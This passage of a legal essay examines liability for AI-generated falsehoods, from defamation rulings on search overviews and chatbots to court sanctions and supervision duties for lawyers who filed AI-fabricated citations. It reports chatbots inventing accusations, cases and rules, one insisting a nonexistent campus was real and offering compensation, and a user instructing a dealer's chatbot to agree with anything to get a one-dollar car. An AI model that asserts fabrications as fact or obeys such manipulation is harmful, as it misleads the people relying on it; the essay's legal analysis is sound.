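On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court granted an interim injunction against most of the claims in the overviews (LG München I, 2026, 26 O 869/26). German law normally requires a search engine to act only once it learns of an obvious violation, because it helps people find what others have written. But the court held that the overview was Google's own content. The model had evaluated the results in its own words and under its own headings, and had made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Only Google could influence the model, and it could compare a summary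 with the pages it summarised without contacting the people who wrote them.

The judges added that people do not need AI overviews to use the internet, so there was less reason to protect the overviews than to protect search itself. They were also concerned that the publisher would otherwise have nobody to sue, because no linked website had made the accusation.

Google's lawyers argued that users can check an overview by following its links, and know not to trust AI output blindly. The court answered that whoever makes a false statement is normally liable for it, even if readers could discover the truth through further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

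The overview in this case had no notice that it might be unreliable, so the ruling does not settle what effect a prominent warning would have. Because the publisher had complained, the judges left open whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint. They also did not find that Google had been careless, since German law allows this kind of injunction without fault. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

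A year earlier, in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court had ruled for the developer, on facts much more favourable to it. Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found this suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

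Judge Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fabricated information, and he had seen repeated disclaimers. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had also displayed warnings that it could not open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period in which it was filed.

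Walters also failed to prove negligence. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. The judge said this would be strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every mistake however much care it took. Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damage. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the claim so weak that the ruling offers only limited insight into other claims.

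In a brief reported in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters had compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who passes on a story while admitting that it may be untrue. The comparison is apt, because a warning lets the listener doubt the story but does not protect the person it is about if the listener believes it anyway. Judge Cason did not have to address that problem, because Riehl had not believed the output.

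The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Riehl was a single reader who had been well warned, whereas anyone who searched for the Munich publisher could have seen the overview, which carried no warning. The German court could also order Google to stop without finding it at fault, while Walters had to prove fault. On the UKJT's analysis, English courts would treat a clear warning as part of the context when deciding whether a statement is defamatory, so a warning might help a defendant without being a complete defence.

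### Whether a warning should shift the risk

A Chinese case more directly concerns a user who received a wrong answer. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang used an AI application to look up a university. According to Sixth Tone, a news site, the output described a campus that did not exist and kept stating that it was real. When Liang produced evidence that it was not, the application generated a reply offering to compensate him if it was wrong and suggesting that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there and lost. The lawyers Song and Wang report that the court found the developer had taken reasonable care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and by reminding users that the output might be wrong. The judgment is final, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*.

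The warning helped that developer show it had been careful. In *Hedley Byrne* the disclaimer prevented a duty from arising, and a warning can also make a user's reliance unreasonable. In *UKJT consultation*, which discusses the draft Legal Statement, CMS expects English claims to depend on whether somebody assumed responsibility for the chatbot's information and whether relying on it was reasonable in the context.

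A company that argues any visible warning should shift the risk to the user is relying on four premises, each of which is open to objection.

1. *The warning tells users that an answer may be wrong.* It does so only in general terms. It does not identify the wrong answer, and people soon stop noticing a line that appears under every reply. The company's marketing may also contradict it. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests that a chatbot sold as an "intelligent assistant" arguably promises a service comparable to a human secretary's, and rejects the idea that contract terms and fixed warnings alone should define the provider's duty.

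2. *A user who has seen the warning can easily check the answer.* This depends on the question. A passenger can compare an answer about fares with the airline's policy page, provided that the passenger realises which of the two prevails. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may need a pharmacist. The company can often check more cheaply, since correcting one answer about its own policy protects every later customer.

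3. *Anyone who could easily check, and does not, relies unreasonably.* English law has long rejected this as a general rule. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881) a solicitor overstated the income of his practice, and the buyer did not properly examine papers that would have revealed the truth. The Court of Appeal still released the buyer from the contract. A court can also reduce damages when claimants were partly to blame, which is often fairer than refusing them altogether. By Enyo Law's account, the UKJT thinks such a reduction less likely for a consumer than for a commercial user.

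4. *The law should hold users to a warning they have seen.* British statutes do so only within limits. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 subjects business disclaimers of liability for negligence to a test of reasonableness, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires notices to consumers to be fair. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990) a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and disclaimed responsibility to the buyer. The House of Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable, partly because such buyers commonly relied on the lender's valuation and surveyors could insure against mistakes. There is also a practical objection. A company that could avoid liability by adding one line of text would have less reason to test its chatbot.

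These objections show that the argument doesn't hold as a general rule, but a warning can still matter. It should matter most when it tells users, before they act, where to find a better answer, and when the company knows little more about the subject than they do.

### A refund, a tax question and a one-dollar car

Suppose a retailer's chatbot tells a shopper that she can return a coat within 60 days, when the limit is 30, and a line under the chat window reads "AI can make mistakes". This warning should not help the retailer much. The retailer wrote the policy and could probably have found the error with a few test questions, while the shopper has no reason to think the chatbot is wrong about the retailer's own rules. The retailer would have a better argument if a notice beside the answer linked to the refunds page and said that page prevails.

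The shopper must still have lost something by relying on the answer. If she asked on day 20 and put off returning the coat until day 45, the answer cost her the refund. If she first asked on day 40, she had already lost her right to return it, so she has no claim for negligent misrepresentation unless she spent money because of the answer, such as on return postage.

Suppose a British bank's chatbot tells a saver that her first £1,000 of interest is tax-free. That is true for basic-rate taxpayers, but higher-rate taxpayers have an allowance of only £500. The bank did not write the tax rules and may not know the saver's income. If the chatbot describes its answer as general information and directs her to the tax authority, she would struggle to show that the bank had assumed responsibility for her tax position. The warning would count for much less if the chatbot had asked for her salary and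 calculated a figure for her. Even then, she could not claim for tax she would have owed anyway, though she might claim for a penalty, or for tax she could have avoided by moving the money into a tax-free account.

A user who manipulates a chatbot into making an absurd promise has the weakest claim, whether or not there was a warning. In December 2023 a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with anything a customer said, then got it to accept one dollar for a new Chevrolet. Someone who deliberately produces an answer this way cannot reasonably rely on it. A claim in contract would probably fail too, although the UKJT's statement does not cover how contracts are formed. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939) a seller of hare skins mistakenly quoted a price per pound instead of per skin. An English court refused to hold the seller to that price because the buyer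 must have noticed the mistake. In Liang's case, the Hangzhou court did not treat the offer of compensation as binding on the developer.

Generous but believable promises are harder to judge. A customer who haggles politely with a furniture shop's chatbot and gets 15% off may well think the shop has set it up to bargain. If the shop let the chatbot discuss prices and did not tell customers that only staff could agree a discount, the customer has a good case for keeping the 15%.

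## The duty to check AI-written court filings

Judges have ruled far more often on AI output in court filings than on chatbots, because they can sanction a lawyer without waiting for anyone to sue. These rulings contain most of what judges have said so far about how carefully people should check AI output. They rest on different rules from negligence law, although it is tempting to use them as evidence of the standard of care in negligence.

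### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is the main rule in American federal trial courts. A lawyer who signs and files a document certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. The test is objective, so a lawyer can break the rule while honestly believing that an invented case is real. But some federal courts, including those in New York, require bad faith when the judge, rather than the opponent, raises the matter, because the lawyer then has no chance to withdraw the document first.

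Under Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, federal appeals courts can order payment of the other side's legal fees and up to twice its costs if an appeal is frivolous. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, which includes Tennessee, confirmed that this rule does not require intent. It also held that the way lawyers argue an appeal can make it frivolous, even if better arguments might have won. Rule 46 also lets appeals courts discipline lawyers for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar". The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reads that phrase to include frivolous arguments and misrepresentations of the law.

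Courts also have an inherent power to protect their own proceedings, which gives them a wider choice of penalties. In the Sixth Circuit, they can use this power only against conduct in bad faith or something close to it. Professional conduct rules add duties of competence, diligence and candour. A lawyer can breach the duties of competence and diligence without acting in bad faith. California's candour rule prohibits knowingly false statements to a court, though a judge may infer knowledge from the circumstances.

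Few of these rules mention AI. The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output, but decided in 2024 that the existing rules were enough, as it recalled in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026). Florida has since chosen a more explicit rule that requires filings to include verification that the legal authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

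### From *Mata* to the appeals courts

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York, made the problem famous. According to the Fifth Circuit, a brief written with ChatGPT cited seven cases that did not exist, one of which listed a real Texas judge as a panel member. When the court ordered copies of the cases, the passenger's lawyer asked ChatGPT for them and filed what it produced. Judge Castel described the legal analysis in one of them as "gibberish". He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000, adding that the position would have been quite different if they had admitted what they had done early on.

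In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his drafts and other AI tools to look for errors, but had not read the result before filing it. The judges said that no court paper should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. They refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications.

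Federal appeals courts took up this wording in 2026. In *Fletcher*, decided on 18 February, the lawyer Heather Hersh was appealing against sanctions imposed on a colleague for suing without investigating his client's claims. Her reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. She first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges checked the case summaries on the free websites she named and did not find the quotations. Hersh admitted using AI only when the court asked directly, and then said it had merely helped her organise the brief. The court fined her $2,500 and said she would probably have faced a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

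The Sixth Circuit was much harsher on 13 March in *Whiting*, which arose from a dispute over a city fireworks show. The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in the briefs of two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. The court ordered the lawyers to provide copies of every case cited and to say whether AI had written the briefs. They answered that the order was void because a clerk had signed it. The court fined them $15,000 each and made them pay the city's legal fees and double its costs. It explained that the misconduct affected three appeals and that smaller fines had not deterred others. Both men had been in trouble before for dishonesty towards courts.

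According to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the court did not expressly find that AI had produced the citations, and it did not need to, because the lawyers were responsible for them either way. To impose the fines, the court had to find bad faith, and it relied partly on the lawyers' attempt to win a result that real law did not allow. That reason alone would make the bad-faith requirement rather weak, because it could apply to almost anyone who files an invented case. The lawyers' refusal to explain themselves was better evidence of bad faith.

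A lawyer who admits the error can still face penalties. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer admitted that he had drafted appeal briefs with AI and filed them without properly verifying the citations. The Sixth Circuit removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*.

### The lawyers who did not read their cases

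*LNU v. Blanche* (2026) gives the fullest account of the duty. In that case, the Ninth Circuit disciplined two California immigration lawyers on 3 June. Mike Singh Sethi had signed the briefs for three asylum seekers, and William Rounds argued their case. The opening brief cited two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real opinions that did not contain them. The government's lawyers did not point out these errors.

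At Sethi's firm, law graduates not yet licensed to practise wrote the legal arguments and chose the cases to support them. The firm said that it prohibited the graduates from using AI and required them to check their citations, but no licensed lawyer had read the cases. Sethi and Rounds said that they "do not normally vet citations" when reviewing these drafts, which the judges called an extraordinary confession.

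Rounds found the two invented cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to correct what he called "typographical errors" by replacing the cases with two real ones that had similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Neither supported the points in the brief. At the hearing Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded under further questioning that the writer might have done so. Both lawyers later accepted that unauthorised AI use had probably caused the errors.

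The judges distinguished fabrications from inaccuracies, terms they took from a study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, and thought inaccuracies might be more dangerous to the profession in the long run. In one such inaccuracy, Sethi's reply brief cited a real case, *Singh v. Gonzales*, on whether translation errors should count against an applicant's credibility, but the case was about an application that had arrived too late.

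The judges held that a lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", not while researching or drafting. They did not discipline anyone for using AI. It therefore makes no difference whether a chatbot or a person invented a case. Sethi attested by signing the briefs that he had reviewed them and was responsible for their accuracy, so he could not blame the writers or excuse himself by saying he did not know how the writers worked.

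Anyone who files a document with the court must read every authority it cites, to make sure the authority is real, correctly attributed and accurately described. Sethi and Rounds argued that some citations concerned minor points that nobody strongly disputed. The judges replied that even a minor point needs real support. Other cases might have supported the same arguments, but it was Sethi's job to cite them. The judges made an exception for genuine typing errors, but "Eduardo" was too unlike *Udo* to be one.

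The firm's ban on AI made no difference either. The two lawyers cited it to explain why they had not suspected AI, but they had not produced a written copy, and the judges called it irrelevant. The ban did not make it plausible that an invented case was a typing error, and Rounds could not have known that everyone had obeyed it. A ban would be an even weaker defence to careless filing, because the person who signs a brief cannot tell from it whether the citations are correct.

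The court fined Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. It also ordered them to send the decision to their clients, opponents and the presiding judges in all their pending cases. For two years, every lawyer in the firm must state under penalty of perjury whether AI was used in a filing. The judges said the discipline, including the suspension, was severe because of the repeated lack of candour. Even after the court had demanded an explanation, Sethi corrected invented citations in another case but described them only as errors. The judges said that a prompt admission and apology might have led to a lighter sanction. They also said that a lawyer who discovers an AI error in a filing must tell the court and the opponent immediately and explain how it arose.

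The decision is a published precedent in the Ninth Circuit, but it applies that court's rules and California's code of conduct. Courts elsewhere may find it persuasive but are not bound by it.

### The English cases

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales heard two cases together under its inherent power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe to the court. Dame Victoria Sharp said that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of judgments and legislation, before using them to advise clients or putting them before a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on research that someone else has done with AI.

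One of the cases concerned Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister who cited five invented cases on behalf of a homeless man. When the council's solicitor questioned them, the man's solicitors sent a reply Forey had drafted, which dismissed the problems as "cosmetic errors". At an earlier hearing, Mr Justice Ritchie made a wasted costs order requiring Forey and the solicitors, a charity called Haringey Law Centre, to pay the council £2,000 each. A court can make this order only if a lawyer has acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently and caused someone unnecessary legal costs. The judge was sure the conduct had been improper and unreasonable. He said that putting AI text into a court document without checking it would also have been negligent, but he could not determine whether Forey had used AI. She denied using it deliberately, though she later suggested she might have picked up AI-generated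 summaries while searching the internet.

In the other case, a solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on legal research that his client had done with public AI tools. The client was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank. The judge's assistant listed 45 citations, 18 of which were to cases that did not exist. The research also attributed an invented decision to the judge who was hearing the application.

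The High Court considered whether either lawyer might be in contempt of court, which can lead to prison. Negligence is not enough for contempt, because the lawyer must know that the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true. Hussain had believed the citations, so his conduct did not meet the test. Forey's conduct met it because she had either cited fake cases deliberately or been untruthful about using AI. The court still did not start contempt proceedings, partly because of her inexperience and doubts about her training. It referred both lawyers to their regulators.

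Another English case, *Re an Office-Holder; Cork v Smith* (2026), concerned two letters that Pinsent Masons, a large law firm, sent to the court about a routine application to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to other practitioners. Judge Mullen had asked what power allowed him to release a liquidator from liability. A junior lawyer put the question to an AI tool that the firm was testing. The tool produced an invented text for rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules, along with repeated advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website. No one had brought a negligence claim, but some commentary presented the case as a ruling on negligence, including an article that the law firm Interlegal reposted as *Court holds that failure to check AI is negligent*.

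The junior apparently never checked the text, and neither did the two more senior lawyers who approved the letter. The junior removed the quotation marks but left the words looking like a quotation, then sent the letter to the court nine minutes after the tool last recommended verifying the text. When the judge wrote back that no such rule existed, the firm sent a second letter, again drafted with AI, which described the invented text as a summary of several real provisions.

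Judge Mullen had to decide only whether to take further action against the lawyers. He heard no cross-examination, had no statement from the junior and expressly made no final findings of fact. On the evidence he had, he thought that both senior lawyers should have checked the rule and that supervision had failed. He accepted that neither of them had meant to mislead him. He had more doubts about the junior's honesty, but thought it disproportionate to pursue contempt. The published judgment was a public rebuke to the firm and the two senior lawyers, and he left any further penalty to the solicitors' regulator, to which the firm had already reported itself. He said that if the firm had explained the error truthfully and apologised when he first questioned it, he might have required only that it cover its clients' costs. *Cork* is evidence of what a judge expects from solicitors and would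 carry some weight in a later negligence claim, but it did not establish that the firm was liable in negligence.

### How many cases there are

Counts of these cases usually come from a public list kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris. At the end of 2025 it contained 712 decisions from around the world, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026).

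Many of these cases involve people representing themselves. But the Fifth Circuit consulted the list in February 2026 and counted 239 American cases in which lawyers were responsible.

The penalties range from a warning to suspension and large awards of legal fees. In one entry in Charlotin's list, a Californian labour board only warned a self-represented party who had cited three fabricated cases. An average fine would be a poor summary of the range because it would leave out cases that ended in a warning or a referral to a regulator. The appeal rulings of 2026 are not typical either, because most of those lawyers had misled the court or had been sanctioned before, and such cases are more likely to lead to a long published opinion.

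Charlotin explained, in a description reproduced by beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the list covers decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, not every fake citation or every use of AI in court. It omits errors that nobody noticed or that a lawyer corrected without a ruling. The government's lawyers missed the invented cases in *LNU*, and Judge Mullen checked the rule in *Cork* only because its wording surprised him. The total may also be rising partly because judges are looking harder. The list does not record how many filings used AI without errors, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. At Stanford CIS, a research centre for internet law, an analysis of American lawyers' cases included a warning that its sample had become outdated almost immediately.

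### From sanctions to negligence

A client who has lost money through unchecked AI output might argue that these rulings settle the standard of care. Judges have repeatedly said that a competent lawyer checks AI output before using it, and negligence law also requires professional competence. On this argument, a lawyer who skips the check has been negligent, and so has a consultancy or any other organisation that publishes unchecked AI work.

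The argument is fairly good for lawyers' own work. Lawyers owe a duty of competence to clients as well as to courts, and in *Ayinde* the court expressly applied the duty to check to legal advice. The English wasted costs cases support the argument more directly. In *Ridehalgh v Horsefield* (1994) the Court of Appeal said that an applicant who relies on a lawyer's negligence must prove the same failure of competence as in a negligence action. A solicitor who gave a client advice based on an invented case would struggle to show, as *Bolam* requires, that a responsible body of solicitors would defend the practice. However, breaking a professional rule does not automatically make a lawyer liable. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a violation does not in itself give the client a claim, though it may be evidence that the lawyer fell below the standard of care.

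Proving loss would be a further obstacle, because several of the clients in these cases got what they wanted. The asylum seekers in *LNU* won their appeal. The Fifth Circuit overturned the sanctions against Hersh's colleague before it fined Hersh. The council had housed Ayinde before the costs hearing, and the clients in *Cork* obtained their transfer order. It is hard to see what any of them could claim for apart from some delay and extra legal fees.

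A client is more likely to have a claim if false citations end the case. In *Grant v. City of Long Beach* (2024), the Ninth Circuit struck out a brief made up almost entirely of fabricated or inaccurate citations and dismissed the appeal. But the client would usually still have to show that they would have won with an accurate brief. Lawyers do not generally owe their client's opponent a duty of care in negligence, but courts can compensate the opponent for lost time and money with costs orders.

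The rule that the signer must read everything is harder to carry over. Hand's formula takes account of the burden of each check, while the Ninth Circuit refused to make allowances even for minor points. This difference hardly matters for fabricated citations, because looking up a case is quick. But reading every source closely is a much greater burden, particularly in a long document.

Courts have special reasons for imposing that burden on lawyers. Judges rely on the authorities they cite, and the resulting decisions may bind people outside the case. Sometimes there is no opponent to point out an error, as in *Cork*. A background report for a company's managers has none of these features, so *LNU* is poor evidence that the people who write one must read every source in full. Its reasoning applies better to a surveyor who signs a valuation or an engineer who certifies a design, because by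 signing they invite others to rely on their own review.

The penalties also don't measure how careless a lawyer was. In *Fletcher* and *LNU* the judges said that candour might have reduced the sanction, although the original brief would have been just as careless. Damages in negligence normally compensate for the loss, whether or not the defendant tried to hide the error. Concealment increases them only if it causes further harm, for example because the client finds out too late to file a corrected brief, though American courts can also award punitive damages for sufficiently bad conduct. Lawyers who avoid punishment may still have been careless. Hussain was not in contempt, but the High Court called his failure to check "lamentable".

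The part of these rulings that applies most easily to other professions is about what people ought to know. In *Ayinde* the High Court said that the risks of using AI for legal research were now well known. The Fifth Circuit said in *Fletcher* that ignorance of those risks, if it had ever been an excuse, certainly no longer was. Other professions have had fewer warnings than lawyers, but AI tools also invent sources in documents that are not meant for court, so a consultancy would now find it very hard to use the hospital's defence in *Roe* that the risk was not known at the time.

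No reported malpractice judgment appears to have followed any of the sanctions described here. This may be partly because the clients lost so little. Firms can also settle quickly, as Pinsent Masons did by agreeing to pay its former clients' extra costs, including the cost of instructing new solicitors. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, warned in January 2024 that careless use of AI tools could lead to professional negligence claims. The first such claim to reach judgment will probably come from a client who can show that a court threw out their otherwise strong case because of invented citations.

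## Who in the firm must check

A lawyer who signs a court filing answers to the court for it. In most organisations, though, several people handle a document before anyone signs it, and each may assume that somebody else has checked it. Courts distinguish between a person's failure to check work they were responsible for checking, a manager's failure to supervise that person, and the firm's failure to have a procedure that worked in practice. The firm may also be vicariously liable for its employees' carelessness.

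All three failures were at issue in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. The law firm Butler Snow was defending the state's former prisons commissioner against a suit by Frankie Johnson, a prisoner. William Cranford, one of the firm's lawyers, drafted two motions about gathering evidence before trial. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added five citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and all five were false. Cranford corrected the grammar, then signed and filed both motions. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, skimmed one motion and never read the other, but his name was on both.

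Lunsford explained that his team expected whoever added a citation to have checked it. Cranford therefore did not normally check citations that came from his superiors. The error passed from a partner to the more junior person who signed.

Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three men, removed them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license them. She did not fine them, because fines had failed to deter other lawyers. She released an associate who had only received copies of the emails, and another lawyer whose name Cranford had put on one motion by mistake.

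### The duty to supervise

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, treat supervision separately from a lawyer's own work. Under Rule 5.1, partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that that lawyer follows them. Supervisors are responsible for a colleague's breach only if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and took no reasonable action.

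Rule 5.3 creates similar duties regarding people who are not lawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors. Rule 5.2 protects juniors who follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. It would not have helped Cranford, because no one could reasonably argue that a lawyer may file citations that nobody has checked.

Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require only reasonable efforts, so they are closer to negligence law than the signer's duty to read every case is. Judge Manasco did not apply them, but much of her criticism of Lunsford concerned supervision. He had never required, or even asked, anyone to verify citations. She also held him responsible for his name on the motions. In England, the High Court said in *Ayinde* that in future cases it would ask whether managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers had taken effective measures.

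### When the firm pays as well

The judge did not sanction Butler Snow, finding that the firm had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct". In June 2023 the firm had emailed all its lawyers to warn them that AI output could look perfectly researched and be wholly inaccurate. Anyone who wanted to use AI for research needed written permission from a practice group leader and had to check the results fully by traditional methods. Reeves admitted that he knew about these restrictions and had not followed them.

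That finding may not help other firms much. Under Rule 11, a firm must share responsibility for a breach by its partners, associates or employees unless the circumstances are exceptional. But Rule 11 does not cover motions about gathering evidence, so Judge Manasco could use only her inherent power, which required something equivalent to bad faith. Butler Snow had assumed that Rule 11 applied and asked for a modest sanction on itself. If Reeves had put the same citations into a motion that Rule 11 covers, the firm would have had to show exceptional circumstances to avoid sharing responsibility.

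It is also debatable whether the firm's procedures were reasonable. The email told lawyers to check AI research, but on Lunsford's team nobody checked what a partner added. Butler Snow's general counsel accepted that the firm needed to tell junior lawyers clearly that they must verify whatever they sign, even if a senior lawyer sent it. A client suing for negligence would argue that the habits of a practice group leader's team were the firm's real procedure. Butler Snow has since promised to check every authority before filing, but American courts generally don't let a claimant use later improvements to prove negligence.

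In *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), Delaware's Court of Chancery considered a firm's position under the court's own version of the joint responsibility rule. Richard Rollo, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, had signed a brief that contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations after an AI tool revised the text. He admitted that he had not verified the citations and attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. His corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In July, Vice Chancellor Lori Will held that a lawyer cannot meet the duty to verify citations by relying on a paralegal, and ordered the firm to answer alongside Rollo. She asked for its written AI policies, an explanation of how it had communicated them to the people involved, and details of its safeguards and training.

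In November she fined Rollo $2,500 but did not penalise the firm. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Rollo had chaired its AI subcommittee. This outcome is better evidence than *Johnson* that training can protect a firm, because the Delaware rule presumes that the firm shares responsibility.

In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a New York appeals court penalised a law firm as well as its lawyer. The brief on appeal cited or quoted three cases that did not exist, according to *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys' Faulty Reliance* (Flanagan, 2026). On 23 June 2026 the court ordered the lawyer, Michael Sanders, to pay $8,000 and his firm to pay $2,500 (Loudon, 2026). New York's rule on frivolous conduct lets a court penalise the lawyer, the firm or both, so the court did not have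 to penalise the firm.

In *Cassata*, the New York case about the architects, the law firm paid most of the money. Two lawyers paid $1,000 each, and their firm paid $8,000 to cover the fees and costs of the lawyers who dealt with the false citations, according to Mealey's *N.Y. Justice Says AI Train Has Arrived For Lawyers* (2026). The $8,000 was compensation, like negligence damages, whereas the payments in *Landberg* were penalties.

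### Signing without drafting

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides cited invented cases, two in the plaintiff's filing and four in the city's. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had relied on AI, and the filings carried the electronic signature of a Mississippi lawyer who had not checked the citations.

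On 8 June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. She found that the two who had used AI, Kathleen Wilson and Kathryn Williams, had acted in bad faith. She fined them $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from appearing in the district for two years. The local lawyers, Shauncey Ridgeway and Mark McClinton, had not known about the AI. The judge called them negligent and careless, and fined them $1,000 each.

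A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient in November 2026. Three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules, but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. In Pennsylvania, a federal judge ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 and told her local co-counsel to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse* (2026).

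The judges in these cases agreed that lawyers break the rules by letting their names go on work they have not checked. They differed mainly over the penalty. McClinton had the weakest excuse, because he had previously let Williams add his signature to documents he had not read. The Delaware lawyer at least faced a deadline, though a lawyer with no time to check a brief can refuse to sign it.

Damages for negligence depend on the client's loss, so a local lawyer whom a judge considers merely careless could owe the client far more than $1,000.

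### The other side's lawyers

Judge Aycock discovered the invented cases in *Withers* when she could not find them herself. Judges increasingly expect opposing lawyers to notice such errors first. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations. It said that lawyers' duty to respond to each other's arguments includes a basic check of the cases cited. It did not sanction the lawyer, because he had cited nothing false.

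Missing the error had worse consequences in a Californian dispute over shared custody of a dog. Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter to the lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos. His lawyer did not spot them and later cited them in a draft order, which the trial court adopted. In March 2026 an appeals court agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on the invented cases. But it held that Torres Campos had forfeited that argument, because his own lawyer had submitted the order without verifying the citations.

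Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, sees a "slippery slope" in sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*. He has a point about sanctions, since Rule 11 concerns what lawyers themselves present to the court. Negligence is different because lawyers owe their own clients a duty of care, and competent lawyers read the cases their opponents rely on. Torres Campos could argue that he lost the appeal because his lawyer failed to do this, though he would still have to show that he would otherwise have won time with the dog.

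A lawyer who notices false citations in an opponent's filing need not warn the opponent before telling the court. In *Leiske*, Rollo complained that the defendants' lawyers should have discussed the errors with him first. Vice Chancellor Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when citations are false.

### What an AI policy is worth

On 18 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street firm, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for AI hallucinations in an emergency motion, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had pointed out the errors. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the restructuring group, wrote in Sullivan & Cromwell's letter that the firm had comprehensive policies and training requirements, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises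 for hallucinated material in court filing*. The people who prepared the motion had not followed the policies. The firm's standard review also missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*.

If a client sued over a motion like this, the firm would be vicariously liable for employees who carelessly ignored the policy. The failed review would also be some evidence that the firm's own procedures were inadequate, because a review should catch a false citation whether AI or a person wrote it. One failure would not prove they were inadequate, since even a reasonable procedure can miss an error.

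A policy can count against an individual who ignores it. Judge Manasco wrote that Reeves had "blown through" his firm's controls. In *Withers*, Williams's firm required its lawyers to verify the output of its AI tool, and the judge treated her disregard of that rule as evidence of bad faith. Wilson, who practised alone and had no policy, paid $1,000 less than Williams. That difference does not show that lawyers are safer without a policy, because Williams had also made matters worse by stressing that her legal points were correct, and the judge did not believe Wilson's claim that she had never heard of hallucinated cases.

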